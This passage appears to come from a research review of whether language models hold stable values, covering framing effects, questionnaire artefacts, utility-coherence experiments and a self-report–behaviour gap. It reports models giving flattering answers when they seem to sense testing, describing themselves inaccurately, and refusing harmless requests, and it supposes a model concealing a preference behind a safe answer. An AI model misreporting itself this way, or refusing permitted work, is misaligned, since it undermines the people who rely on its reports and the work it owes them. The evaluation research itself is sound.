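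Most framing effects are smaller. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that compared a positive description of a moral choice with a negative one. They measured each effect as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation. The average $d$ was 0.50 in experiments that showed each framing to different people. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the published record, and a statistical correction for this reduced the average to 0.22. If opinion is evenly divided overall, a $d$ of 0.50 corresponds to roughly 60% support under one framing and 40% under the other, and 0.22 to about 55% and 45%.

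When each person sees only one framing, an experiment measures the net shift in the group, not the share of people who would change their answer, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. A gap of ten percentage points could mean that 10% of people would change their answer, or that 30% would change one way and 20% the other. With people, as with models, it is also unclear whether a new framing leaves the choice the same, since "200 people will be saved" may suggest that more could be saved.

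The philosopher Joshua May argued that framing effects are too small and too rare to undermine moral beliefs. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, disputed both his estimates and his conclusion. They disagree about whether people can trust moral intuitions without supporting arguments. Neither side concludes that people have no moral values, though some researchers draw that conclusion about language models from similar evidence.

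### What carries over to language models

Language models remove the main practical obstacle in the human studies. Jenke and King's estimates require that nothing relevant has changed between two questions and that the respondent doesn't remember the first. A researcher can meet both conditions by opening a new conversation with the same version of a model, and can do so thousands of times. This makes it easy to run the ten-round test that is impractical with people, using questions in place of respondents. If a model answers some questions consistently and the rest almost at random, its answers will resemble the pattern Converse found in the public. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a mix of fairly steady and nearly random verdicts, which somewhat resembles that pattern.

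Achen's correction is harder to apply to language models because it assumes that errors are independent. A model's bias towards the option labelled B pushes its answers the same way every time the prompt is repeated. A thousand identical prompts would measure that bias precisely and could give a reliability close to 1 without revealing anything about the model's values. Averaging over different option orders, labels and wordings reduces only the biases that differ between versions.

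The human formulas also describe differences among respondents. A questionnaire is reliable when it distinguishes consistently between people, but a study of one language model has no differences between respondents to measure. Testing many models provides some variation, but their errors may be similar if developers trained them on similar text with similar methods.

The 23% in Jenke and King's surveys is better compared with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's noise floor of 8.3% than with Hwang and colleagues' average flip rate of 28.6%, because the people were answering an identical question twice. Even so, that compares answers about elections with answers about family quarrels, so it is better to give people and models the same questions, as Moore and colleagues did.

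Jenke and King gave the same survey to real people and to Claude to check that bots had not contaminated their sample. Claude simulated 1,500 respondents with the demographic and political profiles of real ones. The simulated respondents changed their answers far less often than the real ones did. Jenke and King attribute this to the well-known tendency of language models to give overly uniform answers. If they are right, the extra stability is a flaw in the simulation, not a sign of firmer opinions.

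## The explanation that there are no underlying values

According to this explanation, a language model builds each answer from whatever the prompt contains, with no lasting values connecting its answers. A model might advise reporting a colleague because that option came first, and advise against it when that option came second. A researcher could still average hundreds of such answers into a value profile, but the profile would mostly reflect the questionnaire's layout.

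If the model has no relevant values, then in the formula for the expenses case, pull $= (h - l) + b$, the weights $h$ and $l$ don't depend on what is at stake, and $b$, the contribution of the presentation, settles the answer. This could happen in two ways. In a random version, $b$ changes by chance every time, so two answers to an identical prompt disagree as often as answers to two different wordings. In a cue version, the presentation fixes $b$, so an identical prompt nearly always gets the same answer, but a different order or format can reverse it. A cue is a feature that doesn't change what is at stake, such as an option's position or label. If the number of people harmed also counted as a cue, the explanation would no longer deny that models have values.

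Both versions imply that knowing what is at stake doesn't help predict the answer. They differ on whether knowing how the question is presented helps. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results count against the random version for everyday conflicts, since repeating an identical run changed the answer far less often than changing the protocol did.

### Survey formats and cover letters

Khan and colleagues give direct evidence for the cue version, although their title includes the word "randomness". They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all of which now have successors. They set the temperature to 0, so each model always picked the most likely token, and averaged three runs of each query.

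Their first experiment used 180 four-option questions from international opinion surveys, such as how important religion is in the respondent's life. The researchers reversed the order of the answers, or asked the model for an answer's full text instead of its number. They put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the shifts with 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between people in 15 countries. The format changes often moved a model's answers by more than that.

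This benchmark is easier to exceed than it sounds. One step on a four-point scale is 0.333, so a model passes 0.114 by moving one step in the same direction on slightly more than a third of the questions. The national figures also average over many people who disagree, which makes the countries look more alike. Even so, a shift of that size from reversing a list is a serious problem for anyone who reads the answers as opinions. Because the temperature was 0 and most of the shifts were too large to be due to chance, the format must have had a systematic effect.

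In a second experiment, the models judged job applications. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in two opposite tones, for example individualist and collectivist. There were 100 pairs of letters for each of six such contrasts, which social scientists use to compare national cultures. Khan and colleagues then varied four things about the judging:

- whether the model compared the two letters or rated each one separately
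- whether the rating scale had four, five or six points
- whether the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant
- whether the model had to give reasons.

Of the 24 combinations of a contrast and a change, 13 showed a difference significant at the 1% level. Asking for reasons had its largest effect on judgments about letters with a long-term or short-term outlook. Judgments about letters that accepted or questioned hierarchy hardly changed, which could mean that the models had a steady preference or none at all.

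Not all of these changes are trivial. An applicant and a hiring manager might reasonably look for different things in a letter. The prompt that asked for reasons is also ambiguous, because its instructions put the reasoning before the rating but its template put the rating first.

### Extrapolation and steering

Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few cultural attitudes reveal the rest. They divided 65 countries among the five models, and each model answered a 24-question survey as a typical person from each of its 13 countries. The researchers grouped the countries by their scores on all six cultural contrasts, then regrouped them using only some of the contrasts and measured how well the groupings agreed. Agreement was close to chance with few contrasts and rose above 0.8 (1 is perfect) as they used more.

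Real people's answers to the survey followed much the same pattern, and this doesn't show that people have no values. Cultural attitudes are only partly related to one another, so knowing a few of someone's attitudes is a poor way to predict the others. The experiment is also weak evidence about the models' own values, since the models were playing national characters. Each model played a different set of countries, so differences between models could come from differences between the countries.

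In the steering experiment, the models answered the 180 opinion questions as if they were people from 15 countries. On average, their answers were 6.14 times as far from the real ones as the countries' answers were from each other. A prompt that the researchers optimised using examples of human answers cut the ratio to 1.94. Even with that prompt, the models' answers matched a given country's less closely, on average, than other countries' answers did. But failing to imitate someone else's values is weak evidence of having none, because a model with firm values of its own might fail in the same way.

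Khan and colleagues conclude that stability, extrapolation and steering don't hold in general but may hold in particular circumstances. They also say their results don't make cultural evaluations fundamentally invalid. These conclusions are narrower than the claim that models have no underlying values, which their work is often taken to support.

### Steadier answers to reworded questions

Earlier work had reached a more favourable result. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions, including translations, on more than 300 topics. They asked models including Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4o these questions and checked whether the answers agreed across paraphrases, across related questions on one topic, between multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and across four languages. They also gave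 the English questions on controversial American topics to 84 people to test consistency across related questions, and to 81 people to test it across paraphrases.

The large models were relatively consistent on all four measures. On the two measures that people also completed, the models were at least as consistent as the people. On related questions, the average inconsistency was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for Llama 3, on a scale where 0 means identical answers and about 0.46 means a complete reversal between two options. Models were somewhat less consistent in open-ended replies than in multiple choice.

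Part of the models' advantage in consistency may come from how the researchers measured it. They recorded a single choice for each person but used probabilities for the models. If a model's probability of supporting a policy fell from 60% to 40%, its most likely answer would reverse but its inconsistency score would be low. A person who wavered as much could easily give two opposite answers and get the worst score. A model that put 50% on each side of every question would count as perfectly consistent. This may help explain why the base version of Llama 3, with a score of 0.12, appeared more consistent than the chat version. Moore and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for having a value.

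The averages also hide large differences between topics. Llama 3 scored about 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia. Later that year, in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), Moore said that the models were "incredibly inconsistent on controversial topics" and that people shouldn't ascribe values on those topics to them. His co-author Diyi Yang stressed in the same article that the large models were generally consistent, which also fits the data.

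Moore's conclusion is stronger than the inconsistency warrants. The human participants were also inconsistent about euthanasia, so by the same standard, many of them would lack a value on it too, which Converse might have accepted. But some of the inconsistency could be reasonable, since a person can think euthanasia is morally acceptable and still oppose legalising it.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Moore and colleagues mostly changed the wording of the question, while Khan and colleagues changed the answer options and the form of the reply. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a similar difference within one study. Small edits to a story changed few verdicts, but changing how they asked for the verdict changed many. If cues settle some answers, those cues seem to come more from the format than from incidental wording.

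### Unstable answers around a stable average

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, argue that models have both unstable answers and a stable core of values. To demonstrate the instability, which they call "swing", they asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict the emoji that went with a tweet, five times per tweet at a low temperature of 0.2. Over half of the tweets got inconsistent answers, while answers to mathematics problems hardly varied. This is evidence of random variation on a subjective task. It provides little evidence about values, because several emojis can suit a tweet equally well, or about framing, because the prompt stayed the same.

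Zhang and colleagues tested for a stable core by asking 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. They placed each question in 625 situations that varied in economic conditions, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy. They then converted the answers into scores for ten broad values, such as security, tradition and stimulation (a liking for novelty and excitement). The models' profiles clustered tightly at the edge of the range of human profiles. In 11 of 21 representative models, the answers were less spread out than those of any national population.

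Tight clustering alone doesn't show that a model has a core of values. A model that chose every answer at random would also produce a very steady profile, because the average of 242 random answers is nearly the same each time. One model's spread across situations also measures something different from the spread among a country's people. Nine of the 12 leading closed models scored highest on stimulation, which counts against random answering. But a shared answering habit, such as favouring the positive end of a scale, could also produce a common pattern, and averaging would preserve it just as it preserves acquiescence in human surveys.

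The effects of the situations are more informative. Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed easily, while those for universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence hardly changed. This suggests that some of the models' leanings resist pressure better than others. These changes don't measure framing instability, though, because an economic crisis or a threat to the community can change what is at stake.

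### Why a utility function is easy to fit

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim against this explanation in *Utility Engineering*, where they argue that models have coherent preferences and that this coherence grows with scale. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the results, which largely cancelled out any tendency to pick option A regardless of its content.

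Next they fitted a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher one. To allow for wavering, they treated each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

$$p_{xy} = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Here $z$ is the gap between the two means relative to how much the utilities vary, and $\Phi$ converts it into a probability. If the means are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as the gap widens.

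Fitted utilities predicted choices better in more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. If models chose at random, a quarter of all triples would form cycles, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The rate was below 1% in the largest models, which is too low to be explained by random choice.

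A model with no values can also make choices without cycles, by following a meaningless rule. Suppose a model always picks the longer of two descriptions. If $x$ is longer than $y$ and $y$ is longer than $z$, then $x$ is longer than $z$, so the model will never pick $z$ over $x$. A utility function that counted words would fit its choices perfectly and predict its choice between two outcomes that the researchers had never paired, but we would learn nothing from it about what the model cared about.

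Two of Mazeika and colleagues' other results are harder to explain by such a rule. The larger models' utility for a gamble was close to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These questions listed no options, so order and labels could not have produced the answers.

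Some of the specific inferred values are less certain, because GPT-4o's apparent ranking of lives by nationality disappeared when Khan and colleagues let it answer "no preference".

### Better and worse versions of the same outcome

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether such preferences extend to new versions of the outcomes. Suppose a model prefers a decent generator to a week's holiday, and an excellent generator to the decent one. It should then prefer the excellent generator to the holiday. If it prefers the holiday instead, its preferences form a cycle.

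The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. This gave "ladders" of seven steps with the original in the middle. GPT-5.5 checked 146 ladders, and the researchers kept 100 whose order it could recover exactly and which passed two further checks. They tested 16 configurations of models including GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and GLM-4.5, some with extended reasoning. Each configuration compared every step with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair, with each option first in half of the trials.

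For each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement, a seven-point curve shows how often the model chose each step over that statement. A curve is fully ordered if it never falls as the steps improve. On average, only 59.5% of curves were fully ordered. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. Their choices against other statements therefore sometimes contradicted their own ranking of the steps.

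Ajayi and colleagues then asked whether the steps helped to predict choices at all. For each ladder they fitted

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta(t-4) + \gamma_c$$

to 80% of the pairs. Here $p$ is the probability of choosing the ladder's statement, $t$ is the step from 1 to 7, $\alpha$ is a general lean, $\beta$ is the effect of moving up one step, and $\gamma_c$ allows for how easy comparison statement $c$ is to beat. They tested the equation on the remaining 20% using a measure called AUC. This is the chance that the equation gives a higher probability to a trial in which the model chose the ladder's statement than to one in which it didn't.

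An equation can score above the 50% AUC of pure guessing using only how easy each comparison statement is to beat. The researchers therefore set a higher baseline by shuffling the step labels 200 times and refitting the equation each time. The shuffled labels gave an average AUC of 66.4%, and the true labels gave 91.8%, so the quality of the outcome made a large difference to the models' choices.

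| Configuration | Fully ordered curves | Curves with a significant upward trend | AUC, true steps | AUC, shuffled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, reasoning | 80.1% | 58.0% | 96.1% | 75.7% |
| GLM-4.5, no reasoning | 79.5% | 79.1% | 94.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 74.3% | 70.0% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 58.6% | 66.3% | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 41.3% | 77.2% | 91.3% | 72.9% |
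| GPT-5.4 Nano, no reasoning | 25.3% | 86.1% | 85.4% | 61.5% |
| GLM-4.5 base model | 10.1% | 87.4% | 79.4% | 59.2% |
| Average of all 16 | 59.5% | 77.2% | 91.8% | 66.4% |

The AUC test is less demanding than a test on new subjects would be. The data used to fit the equation usually included other steps of the same ladder against the same comparison statement, so the equation was filling gaps in a pattern. The test doesn't show that a model's choices about money would predict its choices about animals.

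### How strict the ordering test is

A curve has six steps up, and a single reversal on any of them makes it fail. If reversals were equally likely on each step and independent of one another, the chance of getting through one step without a reversal would be

$$0.595^{1/6} \approx 0.917$$

which means a reversal on about 8% of steps. Reversals probably bunch together on curves where the model is undecided, so this is a rough figure. But 40.5% of the curves contained at least one reversal, so the average rate can't be below $40.5/6$, or about 7%. The same calculation gives about 4% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning and 20% for GPT-5.4 Nano without it.

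A drop of one choice in 20 counts as a reversal, so some failures may be noise. Some neighbouring steps may also differ too little for a model to tell them apart, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge. But a model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a fully ordered curve only about 0.2% of the time, so an average of 59.5% is much closer to coherence than to chance.

The test is also too lenient in one respect, because a flat curve passes. If a model always chose the comparison statement, whatever the step, all its curves would count as fully ordered. This matters for Opus 4.6, whose average curve was notably flat. With reasoning, 80.1% of its curves were fully ordered but only 58.0% showed a significant upward trend, so at least 22% of its curves passed without such a trend. Some of those may reflect a strong and sensible preference for the comparison statement, but the score can't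 distinguish that from indifference between the ladder's steps.

The base model's 10.1% share of fully ordered curves is hard to interpret. Ajayi and colleagues attribute it to a strong trend in the wrong direction, but their test for an upward trend was significant for 87.4% of the model's curves. Leaving this model out raises the average share to 62.8%.

These weaknesses also affect the dispute about scale. GPT-5.4 Mini had more fully ordered curves than the larger GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning, and the small Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that coherence emerges with scale. The results show that the larger model isn't always more coherent by this measure. But flat curves score well on this measure, and developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, so size alone may not explain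 the differences.

Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

Ajayi and colleagues also found more reversals on religion and personal freedom than on the survival of species, and suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. The evidence for this is weak, because only one ladder concerned religion, three personal freedom, and four life and species.

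### What survives

These choices were predictable, which rules out the random version for the comparisons tested. The cue version cannot fully explain them either. Each statement came first in half of the trials and the labels stayed the same, so neither position nor label can explain why the models chose better outcomes more often. Freedman and Toni's fitted weights also predicted new choices, which supports the same conclusion.

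A limited version of the cue explanation is still plausible. When the stakes don't strongly favor either answer, a small effect of the format can determine which one the model gives. That would explain why reversing a list changes answers to opinion questions while comparisons between clearly better and worse outcomes stay fairly orderly. On this account, a model may have no value that settles some survey questions, even though it has stable preferences on other matters. Researchers would have to identify those questions one at a time.

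The ladder results could also come from a shallower process than valuing the outcomes. A model might choose whichever statement sounds better, with no lasting ranking of outcomes such as health and money. Opus 4.6 wrote the higher steps to be more attractive, and they may well contain more positive words. A model that responded to those words would choose the higher step in direct comparisons and favour it against most other statements, but would choose the lower step whenever a version of the higher one happened to sound worse. Researchers could test this by describing good outcomes drably and bad ones warmly. If the model still chose the good outcomes, tone could not explain its choices.

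Ajayi and colleagues go further and conclude that the models show regularities inherited from training data more than coherent values. They would want nearly all curves to be fully ordered before accepting that the models have coherent values. That standard is demanding, and they didn't give the ladders to people to see whether they meet it. Many people would probably fail too, judging by how often Jenke and King's respondents changed their answer to a repeated question.

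## The explanation that human-built questionnaires measure badly

Researchers designed the ladder comparisons for language models, but much other work on models' values uses questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. Some researchers blame these questionnaires for the unstable answers. A questionnaire that works well for people might produce erratic scores for a model that behaves quite consistently elsewhere.

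The complaint concerns validity, the degree to which a score measures what researchers say it measures. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, argues that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, so evidence that a questionnaire measures anxiety in people doesn't show that it measures anxiety in models. For that, a model would need to have something that could properly be called anxiety, and changes in it would have to cause changes in the score. A steady score can still fail this test, just as a clinical thermometer in boiling water shows its maximum reading every time without measuring the water's temperature.

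Lin calls this a dual-validity framework because it adds a requirement from experimental research, that a comparison should isolate the cause being studied. If a researcher compares a model's answers to Chinese and English prompts, and the English prompts are also longer, any difference in the answers may come from prompt length rather than culture. The evidence Lin requires depends on the claim. A researcher who uses a model to sort documents needs to show only that the sorting is accurate and reliable, while one who attributes a trait to the model must meet both requirements.

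### How a questionnaire can create instability

Forced-choice questions can make a model's answers change when it ranks two options equally, because its answer then depends on how the options are presented. The same model might give the same answer every time if it could say "no preference".

Acquiescence, which also distorts human surveys, produces contradictory answers when a researcher reverses a statement. Lin cites work in which models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. A researcher who used only one of those statements would have recorded clear extroversion or clear introversion, depending on which one they used.

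A model may also give the answer that sounds best. Contreras (2026) reports in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* that Salecha and colleagues found models' personality scores moved towards the flattering end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as the models answered more items. A model can therefore answer the same question differently later in a questionnaire, when it has more evidence that it is being tested.

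Some questionnaire items assume that the respondent lives a human life. A model that reads "I like to go to parties" can answer as software and disagree, or answer as the kind of person who usually fills in such forms and agree. The item doesn't specify which reading is right, so a small change in the prompt might determine which one the model uses.

### GPT-4o and the missing midpoint

Khan and colleagues tested the first of these mechanisms on Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of the same 11 countries, with each country first in half of its comparisons. They ran each comparison three times at a temperature of 1. On a four-point scale, which forced the model to lean one way, some countries scored higher than others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the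 midpoint in 100% of pairs, and every country scored exactly 0.50.

Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the forced format created the ranking. That conclusion is probably too hasty, because they presented each pair in both orders, which would have cancelled out a habit of favouring the first country. The four-point ranking must therefore come from the country names or from chance, and a wholly indifferent model should not have responded to the names.

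GPT-4o might choose the midpoint for several reasons. It might be close to indifferent, with faint associations that matter only when it has to choose. It might hold that lives count equally, in which case "No preference" expresses a value. Or its developers might have trained it to avoid ranking people by nationality, so that it gives the safe answer but still has a real preference that affects other tasks.

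Varying the numbers would help to show why a model answers "No preference." A model that counts lives equally should prefer saving 101 people to saving 100, whatever the two countries are. If it still answers "No preference" when the choice is between 100 people and 1,000, it is avoiding the question. If it switches at 101 for one country but only at 130 for another, it ranks the countries despite having chosen the midpoint. Researchers could also ask the model to plan relief for two equally damaged towns, without mentioning the value of a life, and swap the country names between conversations. A model with a hidden preference would give more money to whichever town was in the country it favored.

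Experiments on other subjects suggest that neutral answers have more than one cause. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models. One ranking came from asking the model to compare the values in the abstract, two at a time, and the other from its choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose every time, its two rankings had a correlation of only about 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order. When it could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract comparisons, and the researchers dropped those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7.

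Many of the neutral answers probably came from comparisons on which the model had no firm view. If the model had been evading questions indiscriminately, dropping those answers would have removed strong and weak preferences alike, and the match should not have improved so much. "Depends" is also a sensible reply to someone who asks whether truthfulness matters more than privacy without describing a specific situation.

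When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, some models chose them nearly every time, and for many models the correlation fell to about zero or below. Forced choices in the same dilemmas had produced rankings that matched the stated ones fairly well, so a neutral answer can't always mean that the model didn't lean either way.

In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding an option to skip or decline rarely shifted models' preferences by more than five percentage points. When the models did choose, they favoured the same groups as before. How often a model abstained was a poor guide to whether it was unbiased. GPT-4o's answers about nationality can't be checked in this way, because it never took a side once the midpoint was available.

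### Statements that point in opposite directions

Psychologists detect response habits by mixing statements that point in opposite directions. On a scale of neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item, because agreeing with it raises the score, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, because agreeing lowers it. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe each answer as

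$$x = m + k(\theta - m) + b + e$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta$ the respondent's trait, $b$ a bias towards one end of the scale and $e$ random error. The sign $k$ is $+1$ for forward items and $-1$ for reverse items, so the trait moves the two kinds of answer in opposite directions and the bias moves them in the same direction. If $F$ and $R$ are a respondent's average answers to forward and reverse items, the estimates are

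$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(F-R), \qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(F+R) - m$$

Suppose a person on a five-point scale answers 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool". The scale's midpoint is 3, so the person has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to both has a trait score of 3, which is neither anxious nor calm, and a bias of 1. With only the forward item, the person and the model would look equally anxious.

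Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 chat models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Among people, average scores on forward and reverse items correlated at −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits, as they should if people differ mainly in the traits. Among models, the correlations were +0.61 to +0.81. Under the equation above, a correlation of $\rho$ means that bias accounts for a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the systematic differences between respondents. This share is 81% to 90% for models and 9% to 16% for people.

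The figures of 81% to 90% describe how much of the variation between models comes from bias, not how much of any one model's answer does. If developers had trained every model to be equally calm, the models would hardly differ in calmness, and even small biases would account for most of the variation. But those models would then have low neuroticism scores, and most of the models tested scored close to the midpoint on every trait.

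The results also depend on which models were tested. Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and five answered all 300 items with the same number. Without those five, the correlations were still +0.55 to +0.74. The ten commercial models, which included versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude from the spring of 2026, had an average bias of 0.23 across personality and risk tests, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average person. The headline percentages therefore overstate the problem for the leading models, though Meyer and colleagues still found clear bias in them.

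The bias also explains why some questionnaires had seemed reliable. Across 29 scales and tasks, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with how consistent a model's answers were, compared with −0.41 in people. Scales worded almost entirely in one direction had reliabilities of 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider good. On balanced scales, reliability fell to about zero or below. Behavioural tasks were no better. In a choice between lotteries, for example, a model could look fond of risk because it favoured option B, which was always the risky lottery.

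Meyer and colleagues doubt that the bias is ordinary acquiescence, because some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. It doesn't look like socially desirable answering either, because a model answering so as to appear calm would agree that it keeps its cool and deny that it worries, and the equations would count that as a trait rather than as bias. Each model's bias was fairly stable within a type of test, so random sampling doesn't explain it.

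A psychologist could conclude that the questionnaires need balancing. Someone who thinks models have no values could reply that the cue version of that explanation predicts this bias, since the answers follow the scale and hardly depend on the content. Balanced items can show that a score is wrong but not that a correct score exists. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the fault lies in the questionnaires or in the models.

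### Whether the items mean the same thing

A questionnaire's factor structure is the pattern of which answers rise and fall together. Suppose a questionnaire contains two statements about enjoying company and two about being orderly. In people, answers within each pair tend to go together, while the two pairs are only loosely related, so psychologists infer two underlying traits, or factors. If some models agree with nearly everything and others with nearly nothing, all four answers will rise and fall together, and the analysis will find a single factor.

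Measurement invariance requires that respondents with the same level of a trait give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Let the answer to an item be $a + \lambda T$, where $T$ is orderliness from 0 to 4, $a$ is the answer at zero orderliness and $\lambda$ is how much the answer changes with each point of $T$. For people, "I keep my desk tidy" might have $a=1$ and $\lambda=1$, so a person with $T=3$ answers 4. A model that is just as orderly in its work but has no desk might answer 1 however orderly it is, which makes $\lambda$ zero. If both answer 4 to "I check my work for mistakes", the person averages 4 and the model 2.5, so the model looks less orderly even though both have the same $T$.

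Contreras recounts a 2023 test by Dorner and colleagues in which three models failed this requirement on a standard personality questionnaire. The models agreed with contradictory items, by up to 1.5 points on the scale, and their answers didn't form the five groups that people's answers form. Conventional reliability figures still looked good.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, on subjects from empathy to well-being, to look for structure in the answers. They reduced each model's answers to one score per questionnaire. A single component, meaning one weighted combination of the 45 scores, captured 47.1% of the differences between models. Models at one end were more likely to endorse statements about feelings, bodily sensations and inner life, and less likely to endorse socially desirable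 ones. A habit of agreeing can't fully explain this pattern, because agreement with some statements fell towards that end of the component.

In another condition, the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human. They then built a score from the items on which this instruction reduced disagreement between the models. The score correlated at 0.86 with the shared component. This suggests that the models had differed partly over whether to answer as software or as a person, which would be a defect in the items. The evidence is incomplete, because human ratings of the items' meaning, including how far they concerned inner life and how desirable they sounded, explained only 22.1% of the variation in how closely items followed the component. The raters also barely agreed on which items depended on living in the human world, so the study couldn't properly test that property.

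A questionnaire can fail strict invariance and still be useful. If every model answered one point too high, comparisons with people would be wrong but comparisons among models would still hold. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *GYROval* that survey researchers disagree about how much invariance to demand even between countries, and that an established index of human values fails the strict test. A score that predicts what a model does would be useful even if it didn't mean the same thing as a person's score.

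### Low sexism scores and biased letters

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) checked whether test scores predict behaviour. They gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral concerns, along with a related task for each. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women; for racism, they recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users; and for morality, they gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

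Rewording the items changed most models' answers no more than it changed those of 150 Americans. Reversing the answer options changed the models' answers far more, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test. Still, as theory predicts, models that scored higher on racism also tended to score higher on sexism. The correlation was 0.47, which is only just distinguishable from chance with so few models.

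The scores did not predict behaviour. Their correlations with the practical tasks were weakly positive at best, and negative for sexism and racism. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet its letters described female candidates with many words such as "warm" and "generous", which research on hiring associates with discrimination. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on racism but give more skewed housing advice.

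Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. That would also explain why the tests agreed with one another, since models trained to reject one offensive statement will probably reject others. But each test was compared with only one practical task, and those tasks may not have been good measures either. A model can pick up stereotyped phrasing from real reference letters without tending to endorse hostile claims about women.

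### What happens with better instruments

If human questionnaires are the main problem, questionnaires designed for models should measure them better. Contreras wrote 300 items about things models actually do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, refusing harmless requests and agreeing too readily with users. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Each factor had a reliability of at least 0.93, and the factors looked nearly the same in each half of the data.

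Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 on the same five qualities. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and the human ratings was 0.09.

| Factor | Self-description and human ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 |
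| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 |

Unreliable ratings limit how high these correlations can go. The ceiling is roughly the square root of the reliability, about 0.55 to 0.78 here, and most of the observed correlations are far below it. The guardedness result is the most informative because raters were most consistent about that trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity is a partial exception, though with 25 models its true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70.

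Three language models also rated the replies. On responsiveness, their ratings correlated at 0.53 with the models' self-descriptions, compared with 0.18 for the human ratings. A researcher who relied only on model judges might have concluded that the scale was valid.

These results count against the idea that human vocabulary is the whole problem. They don't rule out a problem with questionnaires themselves, because Contreras changed the items' content but kept their format, a five-point scale on which the model describes itself. The format clearly matters, because Contreras also wrote scenario items, in which the model picks one of four actions, and their ranking of the models was unrelated to the ranking from the direct statements, with an average correlation of −0.07. The behavioural evidence is also limited. It comes from 20 prompts, and most people would want a broader sample before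 calling a model cautious.

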